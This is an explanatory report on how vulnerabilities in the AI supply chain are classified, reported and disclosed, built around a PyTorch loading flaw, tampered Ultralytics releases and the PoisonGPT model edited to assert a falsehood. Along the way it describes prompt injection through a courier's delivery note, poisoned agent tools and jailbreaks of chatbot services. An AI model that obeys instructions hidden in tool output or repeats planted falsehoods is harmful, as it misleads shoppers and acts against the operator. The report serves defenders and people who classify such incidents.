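# Classifying, reporting and disclosing vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain

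## The AI supply chain, the people who handle flaws and three cases to follow

An AI supply chain is all the data, models, software, hardware, infrastructure and services from outside an organisation that go into its AI system. Almost no organisation makes all of these itself, so a mistake in one popular library or model file can reach every product that depends on it. Software engineers have handled such mistakes in roughly the same way for about twenty-five years. Someone who finds a problem tells the maker privately, the maker fixes it, and a numbered public record then lets everyone else check whether they run the faulty version. Companies and governments now use this routine for AI systems too, and how well it works depends a good deal on which part of the system is faulty.

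### What goes into a company chatbot

Suppose a retailer puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about orders and returns. The retailer's programmers write the web page, the instructions that tell the model how to behave and the code that connects the pieces, but nearly everything else comes from outside the company.

The central component is a language model, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The retailer can rent a model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which keeps the weights on its own servers, or download weights from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model. If it downloads them, it relies on whoever trained the model, whoever collected the training text, and often a third party who fine-tuned the model, or trained it further on a narrower set of examples.

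To run the file of weights, the retailer needs other software. It installs PyTorch, an open-source library, maintained by companies and volunteers together, for building and running neural networks. It may add vLLM, an open-source program that serves one model to many users at once. Both come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry of Python software, and both bring in further packages that the retailer didn't choose. The courier supplies the connection to its parcel-tracking service. The whole system runs on graphics chips from a maker such as Nvidia, in a cloud company's data centre.

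*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Plexal and GCSCC, 2026) sorts parts like these into five layers, from hardware up to the user interface; other taxonomies divide them differently. (Plexal is a British innovation company, and GCSCC is a cyber security centre at Oxford University.) At their workshop, about 14 of the 18 survey respondents (78%) reported that their organisation had only limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. These organisations were interested enough to attend, and less interested ones probably see no more. Renting a finished model saves work but hides the layers underneath, so the retailer may never learn what data the model was trained on or when the provider changed it.

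### Weakness, vulnerability, exploit, hazard, incident, flaw

Everyday English treats several of these words as synonyms. The table applies each of them to the retailer's chatbot.

| Term | Meaning | In the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | A type of mistake or condition that can lead to a vulnerability | Software turns a stored file back into working objects without checking what the file contains |
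| Vulnerability | An instance of a weakness in a particular product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability | Certain versions of the model-loading library make that mistake |
| Exploit | A file, program or method that takes advantage of a vulnerability | A model file that runs an attacker's command when the library loads it |
| Hazard | A circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident | Staff load unchecked model files on a server that holds customer records |
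| Incident | An event in the world in which harm, loss or a policy violation has occurred | An employee loads the file and the attacker copies the records |
| Flaw | Any condition or behaviour that allows a violation of a safety, security or other policy, with or without an attacker | The library's mistake, but also a model that promises refunds the retailer does not give |

Confidentiality means only authorised people can see information. Integrity means the information and the system stay accurate and complete. Availability means the system works when people need it.

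*Position* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition of "incident" than the table does. It takes its terms from cybersecurity, where an incident includes an occurrence that only potentially endangers a system. Under the table's narrower definition, a near miss is a hazard. The choice of definition affects what reporting forms record. The OECD's common format for AI incidents has 29 fields on such matters as who suffered harm and how, but *Position* points out that none of them concerns an attacker or the weakness that the attacker used. A person who fills in the form can therefore describe the stolen customer records in detail without telling other retailers which library to update.

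### Who handles a flaw

The finder is whoever discovers the flaw, such as a security researcher, an employee or a customer. The supplier makes or maintains the affected component. In open-source software, the supplier may be a large company or one volunteer with no security team. A coordinator steps in when the finder cannot reach the supplier, or when many suppliers share the same flaw and need to publish together. The CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, has long done this work.

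A CVE Numbering Authority, or CNA, assigns the flaw its public identifier. Large software companies often do this for their own products, and GitHub, which hosts the code of most open-source projects, does it for many of them. A downstream vendor builds the component into its own product and has to work out whether that product is affected. The user decides whether to install the update. One organisation can hold several of these roles at once. The retailer, for example, uses PyTorch and also supplies a chatbot to its shoppers.

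The customary procedure is coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which the finder privately tells the supplier about a flaw and publishes it only after the supplier has had time to fix it. The agreed period of silence is called the embargo.

### What CVE is for

In the 1990s each security tool and database had its own names for flaws, so a company with two scanners could not easily tell whether both had found the same flaw. MITRE, a non-profit corporation that runs research centres for the US government, launched Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) in September 1999 as a shared dictionary. Each publicly disclosed vulnerability that meets the programme's rules gets an identifier made of a year and a serial number, along with a short description and a list of affected products. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can reserve the identifier before publication, so that people discussing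 a flaw privately can be sure they mean the same one.

Other systems are used alongside CVE numbers. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues types of mistake, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds scores and product data to CVE records. Participation is voluntary, and much of the work is unpaid. Funding has also been uncertain. In April 2025 the US government's contract with MITRE was within a day of lapsing when officials extended it for 11 months. In March 2026 the acting director of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said the CVE programme was fully funded.

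The PyTorch flaw in Case A shows why a shared number is useful. OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source packages, lists the names that separate databases give it: GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6, PYSEC-2025-41 and BIT-pytorch-2025-32434. Two suppliers of Linux systems use the CVE number as the heading of their own pages, Debian's *CVE-2025-32434* and Red Hat's *CVE-2025-32434*. A search for that number finds all of these records.

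### Case A: a coding flaw in PyTorch

PyTorch programmers have often saved models in a Python format that can hold instructions as well as data, so opening a stranger's file can mean running the stranger's program. The setting `weights_only=True` turns on a restricted loading mode, which PyTorch's security documentation treated as safe. Ji'an Zhou found that a model file loaded in this mode could still run commands on the machine that loaded it. Programmers who had followed the documentation's advice were the most exposed.

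GitHub, acting as CNA, reserved the number CVE-2025-32434 on 8 April 2025 and published the record on 18 April, according to the CVE Program's *PyTorch* (2025). The flaw affects all versions before 2.6.0, which contains the fix; OSV lists affected versions back to 1.0.0. GitHub classed the flaw as "deserialization of untrusted data", the weakness in the first row of the table above, and scored its severity at 9.3. NVD's *CVE-2025-32434 Detail* (2025) shows only that score under the current version of CVSS, and NVD had made no assessment of its own. CISA noted no exploitation, but it made that entry eighteen minutes after the record appeared, so it is weak evidence about whether the flaw was exploited in the following months.

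Products further down the chain fared differently. The maintainers of vLLM had already fixed their own model-loading vulnerability by turning on the supposedly safe mode. Their fix did not work with PyTorch versions before 2.6.0, as they explained in a second advisory, which the security company Corgea has reprinted as *CVE-2025-24357 Malicious model remote code execution fix bypass*. Red Hat determined that none of its currently supported products was affected. Debian lists the PyTorch 1.13.1 package in its "bookworm" release as vulnerable and the 2.6.0 package in the later "trixie" release as fixed.

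In January 2026 another vulnerability in the restricted mode became public, one that lets a malicious file corrupt memory and possibly run code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) lists version 2.10.0 as the fix, and GCVE's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) credits Zhou again and links the flaw to CVE-2026-24747. A retailer that upgraded to 2.6.0 in 2025 and stopped there has fixed the earlier vulnerability but is still exposed to this one.

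### Case B: a tampered release of Ultralytics

The company Ultralytics publishes a Python package, also called ultralytics, that runs the YOLO models for detecting objects in images. The package had been downloaded almost 60 million times when it was attacked in December 2024, according to Schneier on Security's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* (2024). The attacker put a program that mines cryptocurrency into four releases. The miner started when a user's code created a YOLO model. According to the formal advisory, OSV's *A number of releases of ultralytics contained malicious crypto miner software* (2024), the miner was in the files on PyPI but not in the public source code on GitHub, so reading the source code would not have revealed it.

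The times below come from Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), a security company's reconstruction.

| Version | Appeared on PyPI (UTC) | Removed (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | 4 December, 20:51 | 5 December, 09:15 |
| 8.3.42 | 5 December, 12:47 | 5 December, 13:47 |
| 8.3.45 | 7 December, 01:41 | 7 December, 10:08 |
| 8.3.46 | 7 December, 02:27 | 7 December, 10:09 |

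At least one bad release was therefore available for about 22 hours. Users discovered the problem through its side effects. Within three hours of the first bad release, a user of Google Colab, a service for running Python code online, reported that their account had been blocked for cryptocurrency mining. Others noticed their processors running at full capacity, and one compared the PyPI files with the GitHub code and found that they did not match.

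The attacker got in through a vulnerability in the project's automated build process. The researcher Adnan Khan had reported it on 14 August 2024, and Ultralytics fixed it the same day. Ten days later a code change brought it back, an episode that *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (2026) also recounts. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) traces the first two bad releases to the project's own publishing process, which had picked up files the attacker planted. The attacker uploaded the other two directly, using an access token that nobody had revoked. The attack did not exploit any flaw in PyPI itself.

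Between the two rounds, Glenn Jocher of Ultralytics said that version 8.3.43 had resolved the issue, according to TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack*. The formal advisory came out on 10 December, three days after the last removal. It lists 8.3.47 as the first fixed version and has no CVE identifier among its aliases. It also lists 8.3.43 and 8.3.44 as affected, while PyPI names only the four releases in the table.

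### Case C: altered weights in PoisonGPT

*PoisonGPT* describes the demonstration of that name, in which Huynh and Hardouin altered the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. On other subjects, the model answered much as before. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", which leaves out the "h" in EleutherAI. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of a MITRE catalogue, dates the demonstration to July 2023.

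They then ran the original and edited models on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, and found a 0.1% difference in accuracy. A small difference is expected, since ToxiGen does not test knowledge of the Moon landing. The result shows that a hub that screened uploads with a general safety benchmark would have accepted the edited model, though a test aimed at the altered fact might have caught it.

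Hugging Face disabled the repository for breaking its terms of service, after more than 40 downloads, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). The page had warned that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but it did not mention the planted falsehood. Daniel Huynh, who ran Mithril Security, the company behind the demonstration, told Vice that the company had been in touch with Hugging Face beforehand but had not announced the upload. He thought it unlikely that anyone had put the model to real use. Mithril was also promoting a product for proving where models come from. Hugging Face agreed that the problem was real but called the framing an advertisement.

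PoisonGPT had no advisory and has no affected versions to list. MITRE (2023) added the case to ATLAS, its knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, in November of that year. PromptRiskDB's *PoisonGPT*, a copy of the ATLAS entry, lists the case as an exercise with no linked CVE.

### Why one procedure may not fit all three

Coordinated disclosure works best when a supplier can repair the component before attackers learn of the problem and a version number distinguishes faulty copies from sound ones. The PyTorch flaw met these conditions well enough. It was an ordinary programming mistake, even though it was in AI software.

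An embargo would have made no sense for the tampered Ultralytics releases, because the attacker already knew about them and more people would have installed them while the news was withheld. Upgrading replaces the package but does not undo whatever the attacker's code did while it ran, and PyPI tells projects in this position to replace every long-lived password and token they hold. There were also two separate things to report: the vulnerability in the build process, which had gone through private disclosure in August, and the malicious files that came out of it in December.

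In the PoisonGPT case, it is hard to name the supplier. EleutherAI made the original model, which had nothing wrong with it. Mithril deliberately made the altered copy, and Hugging Face merely hosted it. The altered copy could not be patched, only removed, and removing it did not affect the copies people had already downloaded. It is debatable whether a planted falsehood counts as a vulnerability, since the file loaded and ran as a model file should.

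Bieringer and colleagues argue that applying existing reporting methods to AI security is "doomed to fail". Owners often keep their models and data confidential, so outsiders cannot check a report, and many attacks work against almost any model and so belong to no single product. This claim is too strong for the AI supply chain as a whole. The PyTorch flaw passed through the existing system without much difficulty, and Bieringer and colleagues grant that CVE can matter for machine learning, citing a vulnerability in the TensorFlow library. Their argument is stronger for models and data. PoisonGPT was easy to check in one respect, because the weights of both models were public and anyone with a suspicion could compare them, but a retailer that rents its model has no weights to compare.

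## Choosing a taxonomy: what the published ones cover

A taxonomy is an agreed set of categories, with rules for placing cases in them. At least eight published taxonomies cover the AI supply chain or flaws in it, and they are hard to compare because they sort different things. Suppose an employee of the retailer downloads a model from a public hub, and the file runs an attacker's program as soon as a library opens it. This case belongs under models in a taxonomy of components, under the library's unsafe way of reading files in a taxonomy of weaknesses, and under supply chain compromise in a taxonomy of attacks. All three classifications are correct, so what a taxonomy sorts matters more than how many categories it has.

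### Components: what the system is made of

Plexal and GCSCC divide the AI supply chain into hardware, compute infrastructure, the "AI core" (data, algorithm and model), deployment, and integration and user interfaces. They also name 11 "grey zones" where it is unclear who controls a part or is responsible for it, including rented models, data-labelling services, plugins for AI agents and AI tools that staff use unofficially. Plexal and GCSCC call the scheme a working taxonomy. It draws on a September 2025 workshop with 17 people from 10 organisations.

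The taxonomy is weak on software. It has no layer named "software", so malicious Python packages appear under compute infrastructure, model-serving programs under deployment, and PyTorch among the grey zones. Two people recording a flaw in the same library could easily choose different layers.

A group of government agencies treats software as a separate component. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published guidance on the AI supply chain in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026 with agencies from Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The guidance lists six components: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. Its body has five headings because infrastructure and hardware share one, and NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the New Zealand agency's page for the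 same guidance, also lists five. The revision kept most of the structure, according to the list of changes in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), and added advice on quarantining outside data and on testing whether models perform as expected.

The agencies attach a question for buyers to each risk, such as "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?" They name three risks for data and four for models, but describe the risks of software, hardware and services only in general terms. One of the four model risks is evasion, in which someone crafts an input to get past a system such as a spam filter. Evasion needs no tampered component and happens once the system is running. The agencies include it because a model's builders can make the model more resistant beforehand. This is useful advice for buyers, but using evasion as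 a category in records would mix attacks on sound components with faulty components.

### Attacks: NIST sorts by goal, MITRE by step

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on how models learn and respond. The 2025 edition, NIST AI 100-2 E2025, groups attacks mainly by whether the attacker wants to stop the system working, make its output wrong, extract private information or misuse the system. Supply chain attacks have their own group, and each attack has a short code.

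A supply chain group fits awkwardly into a list of goals, because compromising a supplier is a means to another end. This is visible in the NIST codes that the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners assign to the risks they describe. They map malicious code in a saved model file to "part of NISTAML.05", the supply chain group. They give data poisoning, the malicious alteration of training data, five codes, all from the availability and integrity groups. Model poisoning gets three codes from three groups. Someone who searched only for NIST's supply chain code would miss the poisoned datasets. Low-quality or biased data gets no code, because it does not involve an attack.

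MITRE modelled ATLAS, the catalogue that includes PoisonGPT, on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. In ATLAS, a tactic is what the attacker is trying to do at one stage, such as getting into a system or stealing data, and a technique is a way of doing it. The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics. *MITRE ATLAS*, a third party's capture of the May release, lists 101 techniques. The technique AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010) has six sub-techniques.

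| Sub-technique | What the attacker targets | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Graphics chips and other hardware that models run on | Feasible |
| AI Software | Libraries, frameworks and tools, and the packages they depend on | Realized |
| Data | Public datasets, or the labels that contractors add to private ones | Realized |
| Model | Models that organisations download and build on | Realized |
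| Container Registry | Stores of ready-to-run software bundles, which may include models | Demonstrated |
| AI Agent Tool | Tools that let an AI agent use other services, data or programs | Realized |

"Realized" means that attackers have used the technique in a real incident, "demonstrated" means that someone has shown it working against a realistic system, and "feasible" means that it has worked in research.

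Because ATLAS records steps, a single attack usually needs several codes. An attacker who alters a model, publishes it and waits for a victim to load it has used at least three techniques before doing any damage. Some supply-chain steps have entries outside AML.T0010. MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull*, for example, describes an attacker who publishes a sound component, waits for people to adopt it and then pushes a malicious update. Another entry, on unsafe AI artefacts, includes files that exploit no software vulnerability. Such a file may change the model's output through a supported software feature, such as the template that formats a conversation for the model.

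Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, count more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a project that MITRE began with companies in 2024. MITRE now issues a release every month, so a record that cites ATLAS should name the release. ATLAS has no category for accidents, and a programmer cannot tell from its codes which mistake to correct.

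### Risks and controls: OWASP and the Coalition for Secure AI

OWASP, a volunteer community for software security, is best known for its ranked lists of ten risks. OWASP (2026) announced the current list for applications built on language models on 2 September 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists prompt injection (slipping instructions into text that a model reads) first, followed by the disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency (giving an AI system more power to act than its job requires), supply chain risks, and the poisoning of data or models. The lower half covers unlimited use of resources, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weak points in the way systems store text as numbers for searching, and careless handling of a model's output.

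Supply chain risks were third in the 2025 list and poisoning was fourth. Each fell one place in the 2026 list because excessive agency rose from sixth to third, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, an article by the security company Invicti. This doesn't show that supply chains became safer. Invicti also reports that the list's makers compared a vote with incident data, and the two fully agreed on only one entry, sensitive information disclosure. The ranking is partly a judgement about what deserves attention, so it suits a training course or a budget meeting better than a permanent record.

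The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group under the standards body OASIS, uses a grid instead of a ranking in *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025). The grid has four dimensions (data, model, application and infrastructure) and two stages (making the model, then building it into a product and using it). That gives eight cells, each with its own risks and safeguards. A retailer that rents its model has direct control only over cells in the second stage.

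The grid includes items that the shorter lists leave out, such as the proportions in which model makers mix their training text, perhaps 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from news and 5% from forums. Someone who changed those proportions could bias the model without altering any document, so the Coalition for Secure AI recommends recording them cryptographically. It also recommends a manifest that lists each data source, its version and its origin, with checksums to reveal later changes.

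### Threats to files and packages: Cisco's 22 types

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed list of what can go wrong with a downloaded file or package. It sorts 22 types of supply chain threat into four groups.

- Artifact and format vulnerabilities (seven types) are harmful contents of a file, such as code that runs when a program opens it, hidden program libraries or falsified metadata.
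- Model manipulation and tampering (five types) includes poisoned training data, altered weights and malicious adapters, the small add-on files that adjust a larger model.
- Dependency and distribution compromise (five types) covers malicious packages, names that imitate real ones, and attacks on registries and build systems.
- Operational and runtime threats (five types by the stated count, although the description lists six) covers what happens afterwards, such as theft of data or tampering with logs.

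The last group consists largely of consequences, which makes the scheme hard to apply consistently. For example, a model file that runs an attacker's code belongs in the first group because of its contents, but also in the fourth, under "arbitrary code execution on load". The list also omits hardware.

The 22 types come from a larger framework with 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. Chang and colleagues also include 25 kinds of harmful content, whether or not anyone attacked the system. For example, the framework has a category for a chatbot giving unauthorised legal advice, which ATLAS would cover only if an attacker had caused it.

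### Weaknesses: CWE and its few AI entries

CWE helps programmers name the kind of mistake they need to correct. MITRE maintains it as a downloadable data file of more than 900 weaknesses, arranged from broad to narrow. A typical entry describes the weakness, its likely consequences and ways to prevent it, and gives examples of real vulnerabilities. CWE-502, the deserialization weakness that GitHub recorded for the PyTorch flaw, applied to ordinary software long before people began sharing language models.

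Only a handful of entries are specific to AI. They include:

- CWE-1039, for a recognition system, such as an image classifier, that cannot cope with inputs altered to fool it;
- CWE-1426, for a product that fails to check a generative model's output properly;
- CWE-1427, for a product that builds prompts from outside text in such a way that the model cannot tell this text from the developer's instructions;
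- CWE-1434, for a generative model whose settings make wrong or unexpected output too likely.

CWE-1427, the prompt injection entry that MITRE added in 2024, shows how a weakness entry can establish who has something to fix. It places the mistake in the product that mixed instructions with data, although people often describe prompt injection as an attack on a model. For the chatbot, that product is the retailer's own code, which the retailer can change without waiting for the model's maker. A complete repair is harder because language models have no strict boundary between instructions and data.

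CWE is less suited to data and weights. Plexal and GCSCC described a backdoor planted through training data with CWE-349 (accepting untrusted data along with trusted data) and CWE-506 (embedded malicious code). CWE-349 is a fair description of the model builder's mistake, but CWE-506 is a poor fit because a poisoned photograph or sentence contains no code.

### The eight schemes side by side

| Scheme | Unit classified | Number of classes | Maintainer | Machine-readable form | Main omission |
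|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plexal and GCSCC, March 2026 | Component | 5 layers, 11 grey zones | Plexal and Oxford University | None; a report | A layer for software |
| Allied agencies' guidance, March 2026 | Component and its risks | 6 components under 5 headings | Australia's agency with seven partners | None; a web page that cites NIST codes | Named risk types for software, hardware and services |
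| NIST AI 100-2 E2025 | Attack, mainly by goal | 5 coded groups | NIST | Codes in a document | Accidental flaws |
| ATLAS, July 2026 | Step in an attack | 16 tactics, about 100 techniques | MITRE | Data file | Accidents, and the mistake to correct |
| OWASP list for language models, 2026 | Risk | 10 | OWASP volunteers | Codes that change with each edition | Whatever falls outside the top ten |
| Coalition for Secure AI, June 2025 | Risk and control | 4 dimensions in 2 stages | Industry group under OASIS | None; a paper | A separate dimension for agents and tools |
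| Cisco supply chain threats, December 2025 | Threat to a file or package | 22 in 4 groups (23 listed) | Cisco | Codes in a document and on a web page | Hardware |
| CWE | Weakness | More than 900 | MITRE | Data file | The attacker's steps, and most poisoning |

Only MITRE's two catalogues come as data files that a program can read and check. For anyone processing thousands of records, that may matter more than how well the categories are defined.

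### Agents, plugins and tool servers

An AI agent produces text and also takes actions, usually by calling tools. Many tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a program called an MCP server offer tools to any compatible agent. If the retailer's chatbot were an agent, it might look up parcels through the courier's MCP server and issue refunds through another.

MCP servers are recent additions to the supply chain, and the published taxonomies cover them unevenly. MITRE added the AI Agent Tool sub-technique in March 2026. It notes that thousands of MCP servers are publicly available and that attackers have already used a poisoned one to steal users' private data. The harmful content may be in the tool's code, in the answers it returns, or in its description, which the agent reads as instructions. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool* also covers tools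 that run on the attacker's own server. Users of such a tool have no file to scan, and the attacker can change it at any time.

Chang and colleagues have a separate list of 14 MCP threats, covering misleading instructions, spoofed tools, access to data and the running of hidden code. OWASP also has a separate list for agents, in which agentic supply chain vulnerabilities have the code ASI04 (OWASP, 2025). A retailer that follows OWASP therefore has to consult two lists for one chatbot. The component schemes cover agents in less detail. Plexal and GCSCC count agent plugins among their grey zones and expect agents' memory and tools to change the situation, while the Australian Cyber Security Centre refers readers to more specific advice.

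### Whether poisoned data is a supply chain matter

The schemes disagree about where to put poisoned training data. The allied agencies and the Coalition for Secure AI both list it as a supply chain risk, and the Coalition includes text that an attacker plants on web pages for a crawler to collect. OWASP has separate entries for supply chain and poisoning, so anyone who must choose one has to decide which was more important. ATLAS also has a Data sub-technique under supply chain compromise and a separate technique for poisoning training data, but a record can carry both.

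In Cisco's report, Chang and colleagues classify training data poisoning in two ways. They list it among their 22 supply chain threats, but their main framework puts it under "feedback loop manipulation", even though that framework also has an objective called "supply chain compromise".

Most of the disagreement disappears once "poisoned" is used for what someone did to the data and "supply chain" for how the data reached the system. If a labelling contractor falsifies the labels in a dataset that the retailer bought, both terms apply. If the retailer's own employee falsifies them, the data is poisoned but no supplier is involved. A bought dataset that accidentally leaves out older customers has a supply chain flaw but isn't poisoned. A scheme that forces a choice between the two terms loses information when both apply. This matters because other customers may have bought the same poisoned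 data from the supplier and need a warning.

Text crawled from the open web belongs to the supply chain by any ordinary definition, because it comes from outside, but the people who wrote the pages never agreed to supply anyone. Classifying a case as "supply chain" therefore doesn't identify a supplier to notify. The most useful contact is probably whoever assembled the pages into a dataset.

### Whether a document the system reads belongs to the supply chain

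The taxonomies also disagree on whether malicious text that arrives while the system is running is a supply chain problem. Suppose the courier's tracking service returns a delivery note containing a hidden instruction, and the chatbot obeys it. The Coalition for Secure AI counts reference documents with hidden instructions among model supply chain vulnerabilities. ATLAS classifies a tool's deliberately poisoned response under AI Agent Tool, a supply chain entry. Chang and colleagues place indirect prompt injection, their term for instructions hidden in outside material, under "goal hijacking". OWASP lists prompt injection separately from supply chain risks.

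The wide reading has some merit, because the retailer depends on the courier's service as much as on any library, and a compromised courier could affect every shop that uses it. But if all outside text counts, the category includes every message a shopper types and covers almost everything a chatbot reads. A workable boundary is to count a source only if the system's builder chose it and relies on it, which would include the courier's service but exclude shoppers' messages.

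Even with that boundary, the record needs a second category alongside the supply chain label. The courier can remove the hidden instruction from this note, but the retailer's code will still pass the next one to the model, which is CWE-1427. Both companies have something to fix, and a report with only one category is likely to reach only one of them.

### One common scheme or several linked ones

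With eight schemes in use, a single common one is appealing. Chang and colleagues propose one, arguing that existing frameworks each cover only part of the problem and that teams need one language for testing systems and reporting incidents. They rate their own framework "yes" on all seven dimensions and give no rival more than one "yes". This is a company's assessment of the alternatives to its own product, and parts of it are out of date. They rate ATLAS "no" on agents and tools, which the AI Agent Tool entry contradicts, and OWASP "no" on content safety, although its current list for language models includes misinformation.

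A better argument for a common scheme is that it reduces the work of maintaining mappings, the tables that link an entry in one scheme to its counterpart in another. Eight schemes make 28 pairs (8 × 7 ÷ 2), and each pair would need its own mapping, reviewed whenever either scheme changed. Mapping seven of the schemes to the eighth takes only seven mappings, but it loses detail. For example, the allied agencies map their guidance as a whole to one ATLAS technique, AI Supply Chain Compromise. Someone who has only that code cannot tell whether the original problem was in the data or the hardware.

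People also make mistakes when they map by hand. Plexal and GCSCC cite entry 04 of OWASP's 2025 list for language models for their example of a backdoor in training data, but switch to a 2023 OWASP list for machine learning in general for model poisoning. They then reuse that model-poisoning entry for a compromised connection to an outside service, even though they say the vulnerability in this case is in neither the model nor the data. OWASP's codes are also ambiguous without a year, because LLM04 meant data and model poisoning in 2025 and means supply chain in 2026.

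A common scheme would not remove these problems, though, as Cisco's own attempt suggests. Besides the main framework, Chang and colleagues needed separate taxonomies for supply chain threats, MCP threats and harmful content, and they planned another for agents. They then had to map the supply chain and MCP lists back to the main framework, so their unified scheme is several linked ones. The codes are inconsistent even within the report. AITech-1.3 stands for multi-agent prompt injection in the body and for goal manipulation in the appendix, and objective OB-005 is "system manipulation" in one place and "persistence" in the other.

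A more basic obstacle to a single list is that the same weakness can occur in many components, and attackers can exploit it in many ways. Combining the six components, 900 weaknesses and 101 techniques would give 545,400 possible entries (6 × 900 × 101). Most would make no sense, but somebody would have to decide which ones did. Three separate lists would have about 1,000 entries in total. The lists also have different users. A programmer needs to know the weakness to repair the code, a security team watches for the attack, and a buyer wants to know which component to ask the supplier about.

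The case for several linked schemes is therefore stronger, provided that people use only a few and link them more carefully. The allied agencies' NIST mappings are a good model. The agencies write "part of" where their risk is narrower than NIST's category, and "none", with a reason, where NIST has no counterpart, so readers can see how far to trust each link. For some techniques, ATLAS goes further by storing links to ATT&CK in its data file, where a program can check them. In the July release, AI Supply Chain Compromise has no such link, although ATT&CK has a supply chain technique. A link would be worth adding, because many attacks on AI suppliers use ordinary methods.

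A sensible minimum for a record that has to last is one of the agencies' six components, a CWE entry if one fits, and, if there was an attack, an ATLAS technique and the ATLAS release it comes from. If no CWE entry fits, leaving the field empty with a short explanation is better than choosing the nearest entry, which would hide the gap. MITRE could then see where CWE needs new entries once enough records had the same kind of empty field.

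## Classifying a finding so that two people record it alike

A component, a CWE entry and an ATLAS technique are enough to file a finding, but the retailer can't tell from them whether to update a library, delete a model or replace its passwords. A shared record needs a few more labels. It also needs rules for choosing among them, because two people who read the same advisory can easily classify it differently.

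### Seven labels and what each one changes

The seven labels in this table are a synthesis of published schemes. No standards body has adopted them as a set.

| Label | Values | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Component affected | Training data, model, software, infrastructure, hardware, third-party service | Which supplier to contact |
| Stage of entry | Data collection, training or alteration of a model, software development, packaging and distribution, integration, operation | Where the supplier looks for the problem, and which earlier copies are sound |
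| Cause | Accident, tampering, ordinary model behaviour | Whether anyone needs to search for an intruder |
| Technique | A CWE entry if one fits, and an ATLAS technique if there was an attack | What a programmer repairs and what a security team watches for |
| Security effect | Confidentiality, integrity, availability; each possible or observed | Which data and systems users check for damage |
| Downstream reach | One product, products that include the component, several suppliers | How many organisations need a warning, and whether to call in a coordinator |
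| Kind of remedy | Patch, withdrawal, retraining, none | Whether users update, delete, wait for a new model or restrict what the system may do |

Each label also needs the values "unknown", for a missing fact, and "other", for a known fact that fits nowhere else.

The components come from the allied agencies' guidance and the technique codes from MITRE. Several other labels follow *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which examined 597 vulnerabilities and recorded the stage, root cause, impact and type of fix separately for each. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the AI Vulnerability Database, an open-source catalogue, has a separate view for effects that is mainly for auditors.

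The remedy is worth recording even when the component is known, because the fix may be in a different component. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) found that developers often solved a problem in one part of a system by changing another. Their study, *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (not the Plexal and GCSCC report of the same title), used separate labels for issues and solutions in 753 developer posts. About 6% of the posts reported exposed data, but the main fixes for data problems appeared in fewer than 1%, so "none" will be a common remedy value for some components.

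"Ordinary model behaviour" covers a model that runs as built, without tampering, but whose output breaks a policy. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), a note from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), gives two examples, both ways of getting round chatbots' safety rules, and names eight affected services. DeepSeek, one of the suppliers, replied that this was a traditional jailbreak and not a vulnerability in the system's architecture. CERT/CC then marked DeepSeek "not affected" by one of the two, although the note's description includes DeepSeek among the services affected by both. Two coders who relied on different parts of the note would disagree about whether DeepSeek was affected, but they could still both record the cause as "ordinary model behaviour", because that label does not require them to decide whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability. CERT/CC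 reports that suppliers altered their services but not how, so a careful coder would enter "unknown" for the remedy.

### The three cases, coded

The Ultralytics case needs two records, one for the vulnerability in the build process and one for the malicious releases. The ATLAS names below are from the July 2026 release.

| Label | A: PyTorch loading flaw | B1: Ultralytics build flaw | B2: tampered Ultralytics releases | C: PoisonGPT |
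|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Software | Infrastructure | Software | Model |
| Stage of entry | Software development | Software development | Packaging and distribution | Alteration of a model |
| Cause | Accident | Accident | Tampering | Tampering |
| Technique | CWE-502 | A CWE injection entry | CWE-506; AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Software | No CWE entry; AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model |
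| Effect | Possible: all three | Observed: integrity | Observed: availability; possible: all three | Observed in a test: integrity |
| Reach | Products that include the component | One product | Products that include the component | Unknown |
| Remedy | Patch | Patch | Withdrawal | Withdrawal |

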